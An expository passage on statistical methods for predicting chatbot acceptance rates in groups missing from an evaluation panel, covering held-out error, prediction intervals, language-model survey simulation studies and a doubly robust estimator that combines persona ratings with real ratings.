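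With so few countries, the subtraction gives a very rough estimate. Even if every prediction were perfect, the average of six squared errors would often be as low as 9 or as high as 33. The result can also be negative, which means that the panel is too small to detect the method's error, not that the method has no error.

Noise also makes groups look more different than they are. The true acceptance rates in the six countries have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but rates measured with 100 raters in each country would have a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. For this reason, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, warn against using the spread of observed results to predict future ones. A random-effects meta-analysis combines medical studies whose true effects differ, much as acceptance rates differ between countries.

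### Why intervals meant to cover 94% covered 43%

Noise in the measurements can make an interval seem far too narrow. In the Santiago phone study, Ferres and Gauvin predicted an average for each cell, defined by district, socioeconomic group, gender, month, and weekday or weekend. Their 94% intervals contained only 43% of the measured averages because they allowed for uncertainty about a cell's underlying average but not for differences between the people in it.

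The same thing can happen with an AI panel. Suppose the true acceptance rate in a cell is 70%, and the evaluator correctly predicts that it lies between 66% and 74%. If the cell has ten raters, the measured rate falls inside that interval only when exactly seven of them accept the reply, which happens 27% of the time. With 1,000 raters, the measured rate would fall inside more than 99% of the time, even though the prediction is no better.

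In a separate check on five municipalities, Ferres and Gauvin used wider intervals that allowed for individual differences. These intervals contained 91% of the 3,149 cell averages. When they combined the cells into whole municipalities or socioeconomic groups, the intervals contained every measured value. Combining cells helps because individual differences largely cancel out in larger groups, and Ferres and Gauvin argue that MRP is meant to produce estimates for these larger groups.

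The difference between 43% and 100% therefore reflects both wider intervals and larger groups. The 100% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only five municipalities and five socioeconomic groups. Intervals with a 70% chance of containing each municipality's value would still contain all five about one time in six.

An evaluator checking intervals against measured averages should add the hidden group's sampling variance to the variance of the prediction. For a group that was never sampled, the evaluator should report the interval for the group's true average, which leaves out the group's sampling variance.

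### Comparing the error with a baseline

A small error may only mean that the groups are alike. The simplest baseline ignores group identity and predicts every hidden group from the average of everyone else. If a method and this baseline both have an error of 3 points, the method's use of group information has not made its predictions more accurate. An error of 8 points is a substantial improvement when the baseline's error is 15.

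In the six-country example, the method was itself this baseline. Its 2.4-point error shows that the six countries rate similarly, but gives no evidence that anyone can predict how they differ. The line based on chatbot use beat the baseline when the evaluator hid countries C and E one at a time, but not when the evaluator hid both together. Another control is to shuffle the country labels so that the method gets information about the wrong country.

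The noise floor affects this comparison too. Suppose a method's true squared error is 4 and the baseline's is 16, so the method removes 75% of the error. With 100 raters in each hidden group, sampling variance would add about 21 to both figures, making them about 25 and 37, and the method would appear to remove only 32%. The evaluator should subtract the sampling variance from both before comparing them.

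The baseline must also be tested in the same way as the method. Ferres and Gauvin compared models with and without an effect for each municipality, and the effects greatly improved the predictions. But this comparison left out one cell at a time, so the model could learn a municipality's effect from its other cells. The improvement shows that municipalities differ, but it doesn't show that the model can predict how a new one will differ. An interaction between gender and socioeconomic group made practically no difference.

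#### Scores for individuals and scores for averages

As mentioned in the previous section, Kuh and colleagues found that scoring predictions for individual raters can put the methods in the wrong order. The design of their simulation helps explain why.

They created 100 populations of 10,000 people and drew a skewed sample of 1,000 from each. Everyone had a yes-or-no answer and four characteristics, each with five levels:

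- **Ignorable:** hardly related to the answers or to who joined the sample.
- **Precision:** strongly related to the answers only.
- **Inconsequential:** strongly related to who joined only.
- **Bias:** strongly related to both.

Kuh and colleagues fitted 15 MRP models to each sample, one for every combination of characteristics. They scored each model by how well it predicted people left out one at a time, using a fast approximation that avoids refitting. They compared that score with the model's real performance, measured by an index that rises as intervals widen and rises further when they miss the true value. A good model has a high score and a low index, so perfect agreement would be a correlation of −1.

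The correlation was −0.98 for predictions about individuals in the sample but only −0.53 for the population average. Weighting the scores to match the population strengthened the second correlation to −0.69.

The problem arose with models that included either the precision characteristic or the bias characteristic, but not both. Those with the precision characteristic had slightly better individual scores, but those with the bias characteristic were much better for the population average, and almost as good as the full model.

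A model without the precision characteristic is too high for some people and too low for others, and these errors largely cancel in the average. A model without the bias characteristic cannot correct for the skewed sample, so its errors do not cancel. Kuh and colleagues offered this cancellation as a hypothesis. Kennedy and colleagues later supported it by changing how they combined the errors. If $e_c$ is the error in cell $c$ and $P_c$ is the cell's population share, they calculated

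$$\left(\sum_c P_c\,e_c\right)^2 \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_c P_c\,e_c^2$$

The first formula lets errors cancel before squaring them, and it put the models in the right order.

However, it needs at least one rater in every cell. In a further simulation, samples covered only 29% of the cells on average, so Kennedy and colleagues replaced the missing answers with predictions from a trusted "reference" model. To check this, they compared the resulting scores with scores based on real answers in the cells that had some. Both sets of scores put the models in the same order when the reference model included all four characteristics, but not when it lacked the bias characteristic. The reliability of a score for an empty cell therefore depends on the reference model used to fill it.

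Signed errors also cancel exactly whenever the evaluator predicts each country from the plain average of the others, as in the six-country example. In that case, an average signed error of zero is no evidence that the method is unbiased.

### How far a seventh country could be from the other six

The average error shows how large a typical miss is, but the seventh country could be unusual. To say how far its rate might be from 70%, the evaluator has to assume something about how that country relates to the other six.

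The usual starting point is exchangeability, which here means that nothing known in advance sets the seventh country apart. Formally, the joint distribution of the seven rates stays the same if we reorder the countries in any way:

$$p(\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_7) = p(\theta_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, \theta_{\pi(7)})$$

Here $\pi$ is any reordering of the numbers 1 to 7. The countries don't have to be a random sample, and recruiters usually choose them for convenience. But the exchangeability assumption fails if the evaluator knows something about the seventh country that probably affects its ratings, such as very low chatbot use. Higgins and colleagues suggest that the groups may still be exchangeable after the model adjusts for such a characteristic.

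*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) adds a second condition for predictions about a person in a new group, that the members of each group be exchangeable with one another. Under this condition, raters within a country are interchangeable, but recruiting more of them still doesn't increase the number of countries.

#### With exchangeability alone

If all seven countries are exchangeable, each has a 1/7 chance of having the highest acceptance rate and a 1/7 chance of having the lowest. The probability that the seventh falls outside the range of the other six is therefore 2/7, or 29%. Exact ties would make this probability slightly smaller.

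The six rates run from 66% to 74%, and this range is a 71% prediction interval for the seventh country's rate. An evaluator worried only about low acceptance can say there is a 1/7 chance that the rate is below 66%. The calculation does not show how far outside the range the rate might be, so a rate below 66% could be 65% or 20%.

A 95% interval of this kind requires at least 39 groups, because the chance of falling outside it is $2/(k+1)$ with $k$ groups and must be no more than 5%. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, derive the same minimum for a method that draws one observation from each group. Having more observations in each group does not lower this minimum.

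#### With a normal distribution as well

A stronger assumption gives a 95% interval from six countries. Suppose the true rates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The seventh rate then has variance $\tau^2$, and the average of the other six has variance $\tau^2/6$. The difference between them has variance

$$\tau^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{6}\right)$$

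The six rates differ from their 70% average by 2, 0, −2, 4, −4 and 0 points. The squares of these numbers add up to 40, and dividing by 5 gives an estimate of 8 for $\tau^2$. Because this is only an estimate, the evaluator uses the $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a 95% multiplier of 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96:

$$70 \pm 2.57 \times \sqrt{8 \times \tfrac{7}{6}} = 70 \pm 7.9$$

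The interval runs from about 62% to 78%. Its margin is more than three times the average held-out error of 2.4 points.

More countries would narrow the interval, but only up to a point. The table keeps the estimated standard deviation at 2.8 points.

| Sampled countries | 95% margin, normal distribution | Chance that a new country falls outside the sampled range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±14.1 points | 50% |
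| 6 | ±7.9 points | 29% |
| 10 | ±6.7 points | 18% |
| 20 | ±6.1 points | 10% |
| 39 | ±5.8 points | 5% |

Even with unlimited countries, the margin would be ±5.5 points because the countries really do differ.

Six countries give a poor estimate of how much countries differ in general. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 1.8 to 6.9 points. Six countries are also far too few to show whether the distribution is normal. If it has long tails, countries with very unusual rates will be more common than the interval implies.

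Treating the estimated spread as exact makes the interval too narrow. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the margin for the seventh country would be 6.0 points, and these intervals would contain the new rate about 89% of the time instead of 95%. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, found the same problem in simulated meta-analyses. Intervals calculated without accounting for uncertainty about the spread typically missed their stated coverage, while the paper's proposed method typically reached it with more than three studies.

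When the group averages are noisy as well, Higgins and colleagues propose the interval

$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + \text{SE}(\hat{\mu})^2}$$

where $\hat{\tau}^2$ is the estimated variance of the true averages, with sampling noise removed, and $\text{SE}(\hat{\mu})$ is the standard error of their estimated mean. The multiplier $t_{k-2}$ comes from a $t$ distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are groups. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls that choice ad hoc, and it doesn't always work with few groups. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, tested eight kinds of 95% interval by simulation. In a scenario with seven studies, most covered between 80% and 90% of the distribution of true effects on average. The best, which relies on repeated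 simulation, averaged about 94%.

Good average coverage can hide large differences between individual intervals. In a scenario with five studies, 60% of the intervals from that best method covered more than 99% of the true effects, but a few covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to about 95%. An evaluator with one panel gets only one interval and cannot tell whether it is wide or much too narrow.

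### An error large enough to change the decision

Whether a margin of 8 points is acceptable depends on how the evaluator will use the prediction. Suppose a developer will release a chatbot in the seventh country only if at least 65% of adults there would accept its replies. All six sampled countries meet this threshold, and under the normal model the seventh has about an 8% chance of missing it. Only predictions that are too high matter here, because the release isn't a mistake if more adults accept the replies than predicted.

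For a choice between two AI models, an error matters if it could reverse their ranking. Suppose the leading model's acceptance rate is 6, 9, 3, 8, 4 and 6 points higher than its rival's in the six countries. Its average lead is 6 points, and predicting each country's lead from the other five gives an average error of 2.0 points. The error is only a third of the lead, and the model led in all six countries, but the ranking could still reverse in a seventh. The same calculation as before gives a 95% interval for the lead there of −0.3 to 12.3 points.

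Under the normal model, the chance of a reversal is about 3%. Exchangeability alone implies a 1/7 chance that the new lead will be smaller than 3 points, the smallest lead so far, but it isn't enough to determine the probability that the new lead will be below zero.

These figures again assume exact measurements. If a separate group of 100 people in each country rated each model, the measured lead would have a standard error of 6.6 points, which is larger than the lead itself. Having the same people rate both models usually reduces this noise, because someone who is hard to please tends to rate both low.

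Medical researchers face a similar decision when they ask whether a treatment will work in a new population. Mátrai and colleagues reanalysed seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine, using a depression scale from 0 to 60. Researchers generally consider a 2-point advantage over a placebo meaningful on this scale. The average advantage was 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.0, so the average effect was meaningful by that standard. The widest prediction interval for a new population ran from an advantage of 8.1 points to a disadvantage of 0.9. Two of the methods for calculating this interval gave intervals that included only advantages, so the answer also depended on the method.

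An AI evaluator should therefore choose both the method and the threshold before seeing the held-out errors. In the example with two AI models, the interval for the lead goes down to −0.3 points. A developer who requires the whole interval to be above zero would not rely on the ranking in the seventh country, while one who can tolerate a 2-point loss would. Either rule could be reasonable, but a developer who already prefers the leading model and has seen the interval will be tempted to choose the rule that favors that model.

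## Held-out tests of language models that predict group responses

A multilevel model can use only the facts about a missing group that the evaluator supplies, such as its level of chatbot use. A language model has far more background information from the huge amount of text in its training data, which includes text by and about people no panel has reached. Researchers have tried to use this information to predict groups' answers. They fine-tune a language model on some groups' answers, which means training it further on this smaller set of examples, then test it on groups they held back.

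Two of these experiments concern opinions in surveys. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) held out whole countries, and *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) held out parts of the American population. In a third experiment, *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) held out groups of people who had judged whether social-media posts were offensive. (This is Yifan Wang, not the Zijian Wang of the Twitter study.) Judging posts is closer to judging a chatbot than answering a survey is, but none of these tests used ratings of AI replies.

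In an earlier study, *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, Simmons and Savinov (2024) put real answers from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies into the model's prompt as examples, without fine-tuning the model. The examples improved predictions overall, but much more for some demographic groups than for others, and they sometimes made predictions worse.

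### Hiding African and middle-income countries

Cao and colleagues used the World Values Survey, in which people in more than 60 countries answered the same questions between 2017 and 2022. Each training example consists of a country, a question, the possible answers and the share of people who chose each one. In Andorra, for instance, 15% said they were very interested in politics and 28% said they were not at all interested. The researchers trained the model to give each answer's letter a probability equal to the share of people who chose that answer.

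The training data covered 46 countries and 150 questions. One test held out eight African countries, and the other held out 11 middle-income countries on several continents. Nigeria and Morocco were in both sets.

The researchers scored each prediction's similarity to the real answers as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no answers in common. On questions from the training data, Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, scored 0.650 for the African countries before training and 0.881 after. That looks like good evidence that a model can learn to predict answers from countries nobody has surveyed.

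#### Swapping the country names

Cao and colleagues then repeated the test but replaced the country in each question with another chosen at random, so that the model might predict Kenya's answers from a prompt that named Peru. The trained model still scored 0.826. About three-quarters of the gain from training (0.176 of 0.231) remained when the prompt named the wrong country, so that part cannot have come from knowledge of the right one.

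The control gives similar results in the other tests of the same model:

| Countries and questions | Before training | Trained, wrong country | Trained, right country | Share of gain that survives the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African, questions from training | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 76% |
| African, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 | 84% |
| Middle-income, questions from training | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 | 76% |
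| Middle-income, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 | 90% |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 | 89% |

Across the seven models in the study, between 57% and 88% of the gain for African countries on the training questions survived the swap.

A model can improve this much without learning anything about Kenya. It can learn how people around the world typically answer these 150 questions, which is a good first guess for any country. It can also learn to spread its predictions over several answers. Suh and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, a chat version of Llama 2 put most of its probability on a single answer letter, which is a poor match for any real population.

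The remaining quarter of the gain still matters, because training on other countries made the predictions more specific to African ones. Naming the wrong country lowered the African score by 0.024 before training and by 0.055 afterwards. Cao and colleagues report that doing this lowers the scores of trained models by 16.7% on average, but the drop calculated from the scores in their main results is only about 3%.

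An evaluator who uses a language model to predict a missing group should run the same control. It costs little, because it needs no new ratings and no retraining:

1. Predict each hidden group with its correct description in the prompt.
2. Predict it again with the descriptions of several other groups, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Report both errors, next to the error from simply averaging the sampled groups' real ratings.

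The plain average matters as a baseline because swapping country names overstates how much the model gains from knowing the country. Suppose a method predicts every country's acceptance rate perfectly. Given the wrong name, it predicts some other country's rate, and its average squared error is $2\tau^2$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance between countries. A method that ignores countries and always predicts the overall average has an error of $\tau^2$. The gain from knowing the country therefore looks twice as large when the baseline is the swap instead of the plain average. Similarity scores differ from squared errors, but they probably share this bias, so a quarter may be too high an estimate of how much the country contributed.

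Another reason for caution is that the survey's results are public. Cao and colleagues kept the African answers out of the fine-tuning data, but they could not remove them from whatever text the developers had already used to train the models. Unpublished ratings from an AI panel would avoid this problem.

Like the untrained models, the trained models also made countries look more alike than they are. This lowers the average similarity score only slightly, but it matters to anyone studying an unusual country.

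### Hidden groups made up of familiar people

Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,229 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked its American panel. They trained models on the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, women, Republicans and people with incomes below $30,000. They then tested the models on about 500 other questions, both for these groups and for 23 groups that were not in the training data.

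Error is the Wasserstein distance, or how far answers would have to move along the response scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Giving every answer the same probability produces an error of 0.178. The human lower bound, which serves as a noise floor, is the lowest error anyone could expect. It is estimated by repeatedly resampling each group's respondents and measuring how far the answers shift.

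The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. The last column gives the fraction by which training reduced the gap between the model and the lower bound.

| Group | Human lower bound | Before training | After training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of 22 training groups** | 0.031 | 0.173 | 0.106 | 47% |
| **Average of 23 hidden groups** | 0.027 | 0.171 | 0.108 | 43% |
| Hidden: aged 65 and over | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 44% |
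| Hidden: very conservative | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.107 | 56% |
| Hidden: Orthodox Christians | 0.083 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 30% |
| Hidden: race "other" | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 28% |

The model predicted the responses of held-out groups almost as well as those of groups it had trained on. Both errors were more than three times the lower bound, so the difference between them is small partly because the model had much room to improve on both.

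The training figures for other groups also included answers from people in the hidden groups. No training example described people aged 65 and over, but the answers of a 70-year-old Republican woman in the South counted towards the figures for Republicans, women and Southerners. To imitate a panel without older people, the researchers would have had to remove everyone aged 65 and over and recalculate the answers of all 22 groups. The result is good evidence that a model can predict the answers of a new subgroup within a population the survey already covers, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for people the survey never reached.

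Suh and colleagues also checked whether the model responds to the group named in the prompt. They named one group, compared the prediction with another group's real answers, and repeated this for every pair. Among real people, groups with similar levels of education give similar answers. Unlike the untrained model, the trained model reproduced this pattern, even though its training data included only two of the six education groups. This goes further than a random swap because it tests whether the errors grow as the named group becomes less like the group that answered.

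Among the hidden groups, training helped least for people whose race was recorded as "other". Suh and colleagues suspect that this category covers people from so many backgrounds that the four racial groups in the training data weren't much help. An AI panel is likely to have the same difficulty if a missing group is defined by a catch-all label.

### Hiding groups of people who rated offensive posts

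Wang and colleagues used D3CODE, a dataset in which people from 21 countries judged whether posts were offensive. The test data had about 33 raters per post. Their model first estimates what share of a broad population would find a post offensive. It then reasons about whether a person with the given characteristics would be more or less likely to object, and gives a yes-or-no verdict. For the hidden-group test, they trained a single Llama-8B-based model with one group left out for each characteristic: Oceania, Brazil, people aged 50 and over, people whose gender was recorded as "other", and one of ten socioeconomic levels.

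They compared its predictions with individual verdicts, each group's average for each post, and each post's average across all raters.

| Level | Score | Groups in training | Hidden groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Balanced accuracy | 0.546 | 0.556 |
| Group | Balanced accuracy | 0.570 | 0.572 |
| Group | Squared error | 0.255 | 0.310 |
| Group | Rank correlation | 0.179 | 0.157 |
| Population | Balanced accuracy | 0.632 | 0.628 |
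| Population | Squared error | 0.070 | 0.122 |
| Population | Rank correlation | 0.482 | 0.368 |

Hiding the groups made practically no difference to balanced accuracy, a measure of yes-or-no classification on which guessing scores 0.5. At the population level, however, the squared error rose by about three-quarters, meaning that the typical error in predicting the share of people who found a post offensive rose from 26 percentage points to 35. The model also became worse at ranking posts from least to most offensive.

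Wang and colleagues conclude that the model can generalize to hidden groups, but they note a clearer gap in the second kind of score. For an evaluator who wants to report an acceptance rate, the squared error is the relevant result, and 35 points for hidden groups is far too much. Even the 26-point error for familiar groups would make the estimates useless for most decisions.

Some of the increase in error for hidden groups may be noise from having fewer raters. In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues studied, pairs of raters agreed about the same text 63% to 71% of the time, which implies a variance of about 0.17 in the verdicts on a typical text. If each post had 25 raters from the training groups and ten from the hidden ones, the difference in numbers would add about 0.01 to the squared error for hidden groups, a fifth of the observed increase. With three hidden raters per post,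 noise could account for nearly all of the increase. Wang and colleagues do not report how many raters the training and hidden groups had, so it isn't clear how much of the increase reflects worse predictions.

### How a weak predictor can pass

Across D3CODE and two other datasets, Wang and colleagues found that no single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. In DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the maximum was 1.7%. Two raters from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups.

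A model that ignores demographics can predict individual verdicts almost as well as one that uses them perfectly. Suppose 70% of raters accept a chatbot's replies, and a characteristic that divides the raters into two equal groups explains 6.2% of the variance in their verdicts. The two groups' acceptance rates are then about 81% and 59%, a large difference for anyone reporting on either group.

| Method | Squared error per verdict | Verdicts classified correctly | Error in each group's rate |
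|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 70% for everyone | 0.210 | 70% | 11 points |
| Predicts each group's true rate | 0.197 | 70% | 0 |

Both methods classify the same verdicts correctly because most people in both groups accept the replies, so "accept" is the best guess for everyone. If the evaluator hides the less favourable group and predicts its acceptance rate from the other group's, the prediction is 23 points too high. But the predicted and actual rates are both above 50%, so the best guess is still "accept", and no method that used this characteristic alone could classify more of the hidden group's verdicts correctly.

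Wang and colleagues compared models with and without information about the raters. In the models they trained, adding demographic information and explicit reasoning about it lowered average balanced accuracy for individuals from 0.583 to 0.565, but it also reduced squared error at the population level from 0.120 to 0.075. Testing only predictions for individuals would have missed this improvement.

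Scoring individual answers can also reward a model for removing disagreement. If 60% of a group accepts the replies, predicting "accept" for every member is right 60% of the time but implies that everybody accepts. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found this effect after fine-tuning models on World Values Survey answers from 12 countries and testing them on held-out questions from the same countries. The most accurate model, a version of Tulu 3 70B, improved from 49.7% to 57.9% correct, compared with 52.6% for always choosing each question's most common answer. But the spread of its answers within countries fell from 64% of the human spread to 50%. For Nigeria it was 11%, although Nigerians were in the training data.

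### Predicting how groups differ

Predictions can be accurate for each group and still give the wrong picture of which groups disagree. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) measured this separately in *Population Fidelity*, using up to 687 groups in five countries of the World Values Survey. For every pair of groups, they calculated the distance between the groups' real answers and the distance between the model's predictions for them. They then correlated the two sets of distances, so a model scores 1 if it ranks the pairs correctly from most similar to most different.

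The tests covered models with and without fine-tuning, in 164 combinations of model version, question and way of reading off the answers. The median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, but the median correlation was only 0.06. Predicting the same average answer for every group was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of the 164 cases.

da Silva and colleagues also tried the training data and methods of Cao and colleagues and of Suh and colleagues on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking. The median correlation went from 0.055 to 0.082 with the country data and fell to 0.032 with SubPOP. SubPOP describes only Americans, so its success with hidden American groups did not carry over to groups in other countries. The test covered one small model, and da Silva and colleagues present it as a failure to transfer, not as a verdict on either method.

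Language models can understate or exaggerate the differences between groups, so an evaluator can't correct them all by widening the predicted gaps. Most of the models that da Silva and colleagues tested without fine-tuning showed too little variation between groups, but some showed too much. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found strong exaggeration in four models that answered American and international survey questions from demographic descriptions. In that study, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The models also made the gaps between groups two to four times too large.

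The direction of the error seems to depend on the characteristic and the question. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models answering in place of survey respondents preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups. Persona ratings, which a language model produces when told to answer as a person with given characteristics, could distort group differences in the same way.

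*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) fixed its hypotheses in advance and compared predicted and real differences between groups on 21 questions. The results show how much the choice of group characteristic can matter.

| Groups compared by | Correlation with the real differences | Questions with the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | 0.88 | 86% |
| Race | 0.68 | 86% |
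| Employment | 0.57 | 71% |
| Ideology | 0.08 | 52% |

These figures are for a model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on earlier survey data did not improve the results for jurisdiction, race or employment by more than a few hundredths. For ideology, one fine-tuned model reached 0.54 and the other only 0.11.

An evaluator who tested this model by hiding one jurisdiction at a time could become very confident in it, even though its predictions of which ideological group would answer higher were little better than chance. The hidden groups should therefore differ from the rest of the panel in the same characteristic as the missing group. If the panel lacks religious conservatives, hiding one region at a time is the wrong test, even if it gives a small error.

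## Correcting a skewed panel with simulated raters

An evaluator can easily produce persona ratings for any group they can describe, but the experiments with hidden groups give little reason to trust those ratings alone. Another approach is to combine them with real ratings. A language model helps predict how the target population would rate the replies, and the evaluator uses the panel's ratings to estimate how far off those predictions tend to be. Guerdan and colleagues presented a method of this kind at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

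### A prediction plus a correction

The method uses two models. The first predicts a person's rating from their characteristics, the content of the conversation, and the persona rating that a language model gives in their place. The evaluator trains it on the panel's real ratings, so it can learn, for example, that the personas are too lenient. The second model estimates how much weight each real rater should get. Together they give the estimate

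$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t} f(x_i, p_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s} w_j\,\bigl(y_j - f(x_j, p_j)\bigr)$$

The first sum covers $N_t$ cases from the target population. Each case pairs a person with a conversation and has no human rating. The characteristics of the person and the conversation are $x$, the persona rating is $p$, and the predicted rating is $f$. The second sum covers the $N_s$ cases in the panel, where $y_j$ is the real rating, so the bracket is the prediction's error for that rater.

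The weight $w_j$ is the usual ratio of population share to panel share, divided by the probability that such a rater finishes the task. If raters over 55 have a ratio of 3.5 and 70% of them finish, those who finish each get a weight of 5 and those who drop out get zero.

In the example with three age bands, the real acceptance rates are 80%, 70% and 50%, and the population average is 66%. Suppose the evaluator skips the training and simply uses the personas' acceptance rates of 85%, 75% and 70% as predictions. The average prediction for the population is

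$$0.30 \times 85\% + 0.35 \times 75\% + 0.35 \times 70\% = 76.25\%$$

The predictions are 5, 5 and 20 points too high. With the correct weights, the correction is therefore

$$0.30 \times (-5) + 0.35 \times (-5) + 0.35 \times (-20) = -10.25 \text{ points}$$

which brings the estimate to 66%.

Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the weights are right. The table shows the results if the evaluator instead weights every rater equally.

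| Predictions for the three bands | Correct weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (80%, 70%, 50%) | 66% | 66% |
| From personas (85%, 75%, 70%) | 66% | 69.75% |

The estimate is wrong only when the predictions and the weights are both wrong, and its error comes from multiplying their mistakes together. If the evaluator halved both mistakes, the error would fall to a quarter of its size, from 3.75 points to about 0.9.

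The guarantee for confidence intervals has stricter conditions. Guerdan and colleagues require both models to approach the truth as the data grow, and the product of their errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{N_t}$, the rate at which sampling error shrinks. One model's error can therefore shrink slowly if the other's shrinks quickly enough. They also fit the models on four-fifths of the panel and compute the correction on the remaining fifth, taking each fifth in turn, because a model's errors on its own training data look too small.

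In the age example, the personas did not change the estimate, because with correct weights any predictions that depend only on age give the post-stratified mean, 66%. Persona ratings help when they also track which replies people like, because smaller errors in the bracket make the estimate less noisy.

That gain may be modest. On DICES, the set of safety ratings, GPT-5's persona ratings correlated at 0.43 with the human ratings. If nothing else helped predict the human ratings, this would remove about 18% of their variance, which has about the same effect as adding 23% more raters. GPT-4o Mini's correlation of 0.23 would be equivalent to adding about 6% more.

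### How well the intervals worked

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. In each, the panel differed from the target population in both its raters and its conversations, and some raters dropped out. They ran 40 trials per setting and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true average for the target. The best earlier method, recalibrated prediction-powered inference, also uses human ratings to correct a model's predictions, but it assumes the panel is a random sample of the target.

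| Data | Source of the "human" ratings | Doubly robust | Best earlier method | Persona ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | A formula with random noise | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| PRISM | GPT-5 | 93% | 66% | 0% |
| DICES | People | 86% | 40% | 0% |

PRISM contains real conversations between people and chatbots, but GPT-5 supplied the ratings that the test treated as human. Only the DICES test used ratings from people, with 25 for each of 300 conversations. On DICES, the doubly robust intervals covered the true value 86% of the time, well short of the nominal 95% but far better than the earlier method. The doubly robust estimates had about half the earlier method's average error, and their intervals were nearly twice as wide. Both differences improve coverage.

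The persona ratings in these tests were copies of the "human" ratings with added noise and a constant shift, which largely explains the 0% in the last column. A shift of a tenth of the scale is about 10 points on PRISM's scale from 1 to 100, while the intervals were only 1.3 points wide. The shift matches the average error of the persona ratings on PRISM. In a further test on DICES with real persona ratings from four language models, the doubly robust intervals still covered the truth much more often than the earlier method's.

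How the evaluator estimates the weights matters a great deal. The obvious way is to estimate the population ratio and the chance of finishing separately, then divide one by the other. On DICES this gave a coverage of only 32%, worse than the earlier method. The version in the table learns the combined weight directly, by minimizing a quantity called the Riesz loss. If everyone finishes the task, a cell with panel share $S_c$ and population share $P_c$ contributes

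$$S_c\,\beta^2 - 2P_c\,\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the proposed weight. This is smallest when $\beta = P_c/S_c$. For the oldest band it is $0.1\beta^2 - 0.7\beta$, and the best weight is 3.5, as before.

Every demographic group in the DICES test appeared in both the panel and the target, but some were underrepresented in the panel. White people made up 25% of the panel and about 60% of the target, and people aged 45 and over made up 24% of the panel and 42% of the target. The conversations contributed more than the raters to the difference between panel and target. The results are evidence that the method can cope with underrepresented groups and unfamiliar conversations, but the test didn't include a group with no raters in the panel.

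### What happens without any raters from a group

Two of the method's assumptions matter most for a missing group. One is overlap, which requires the ratio of population share to panel share to be finite. If the panel has nobody over 55, $S_c$ is zero and the Riesz loss for that band is $-0.7\beta$, which keeps falling as $\beta$ grows, so there is no best weight. A neural network that stops after a fixed number of training rounds, as theirs does, would still return a finite number, so an evaluator shouldn't count on the software to report the problem.

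Whatever the number, the correction in the age example now covers only the two younger bands:

$$76.25\% - 0.30 \times 5 - 0.35 \times 5 = 73\%$$

The estimate uses the personas' figure of 70% for people over 55 without checking it against human ratings from that group. The figure is 20 points too high, and because people over 55 are 35% of the population, the final estimate is 7 points too high. The 95% margin of error would be only about 2 points because it reflects the 900 younger raters. An estimate for people over 55 alone would be just the personas' prediction, with no human ratings to correct it.

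The other assumption is that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content in the same way in both populations. Guerdan and colleagues call this "no concept drift". In symbols, every rating $y$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(y \mid w, \text{panel}) = \Pr(y \mid w, \text{target})$$

whatever the recorded characteristics $w$ of the person and the conversation. Suppose again that the hundred panel members over 55 are unusually hard to please, and that 75% of all people their age would accept the replies. Double robustness gives no protection here, because the prediction and the correction both rely on those hundred people. The estimate would still be 66%, when the true figure is about 75%.

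An evaluator can seem to restore overlap by dropping a variable from the data. If the panel has no Nigerians and the data include nationality, the weight for Nigerians is undefined. If the evaluator deletes nationality, a 30-year-old Nigerian woman with a degree matches a 30-year-old American woman with a degree, and every weight is finite. But the second assumption now requires the two women to give the same ratings on average, and the evaluator can't check this with the panel's ratings because none come from Nigerians.

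### For whom persona ratings are accurate

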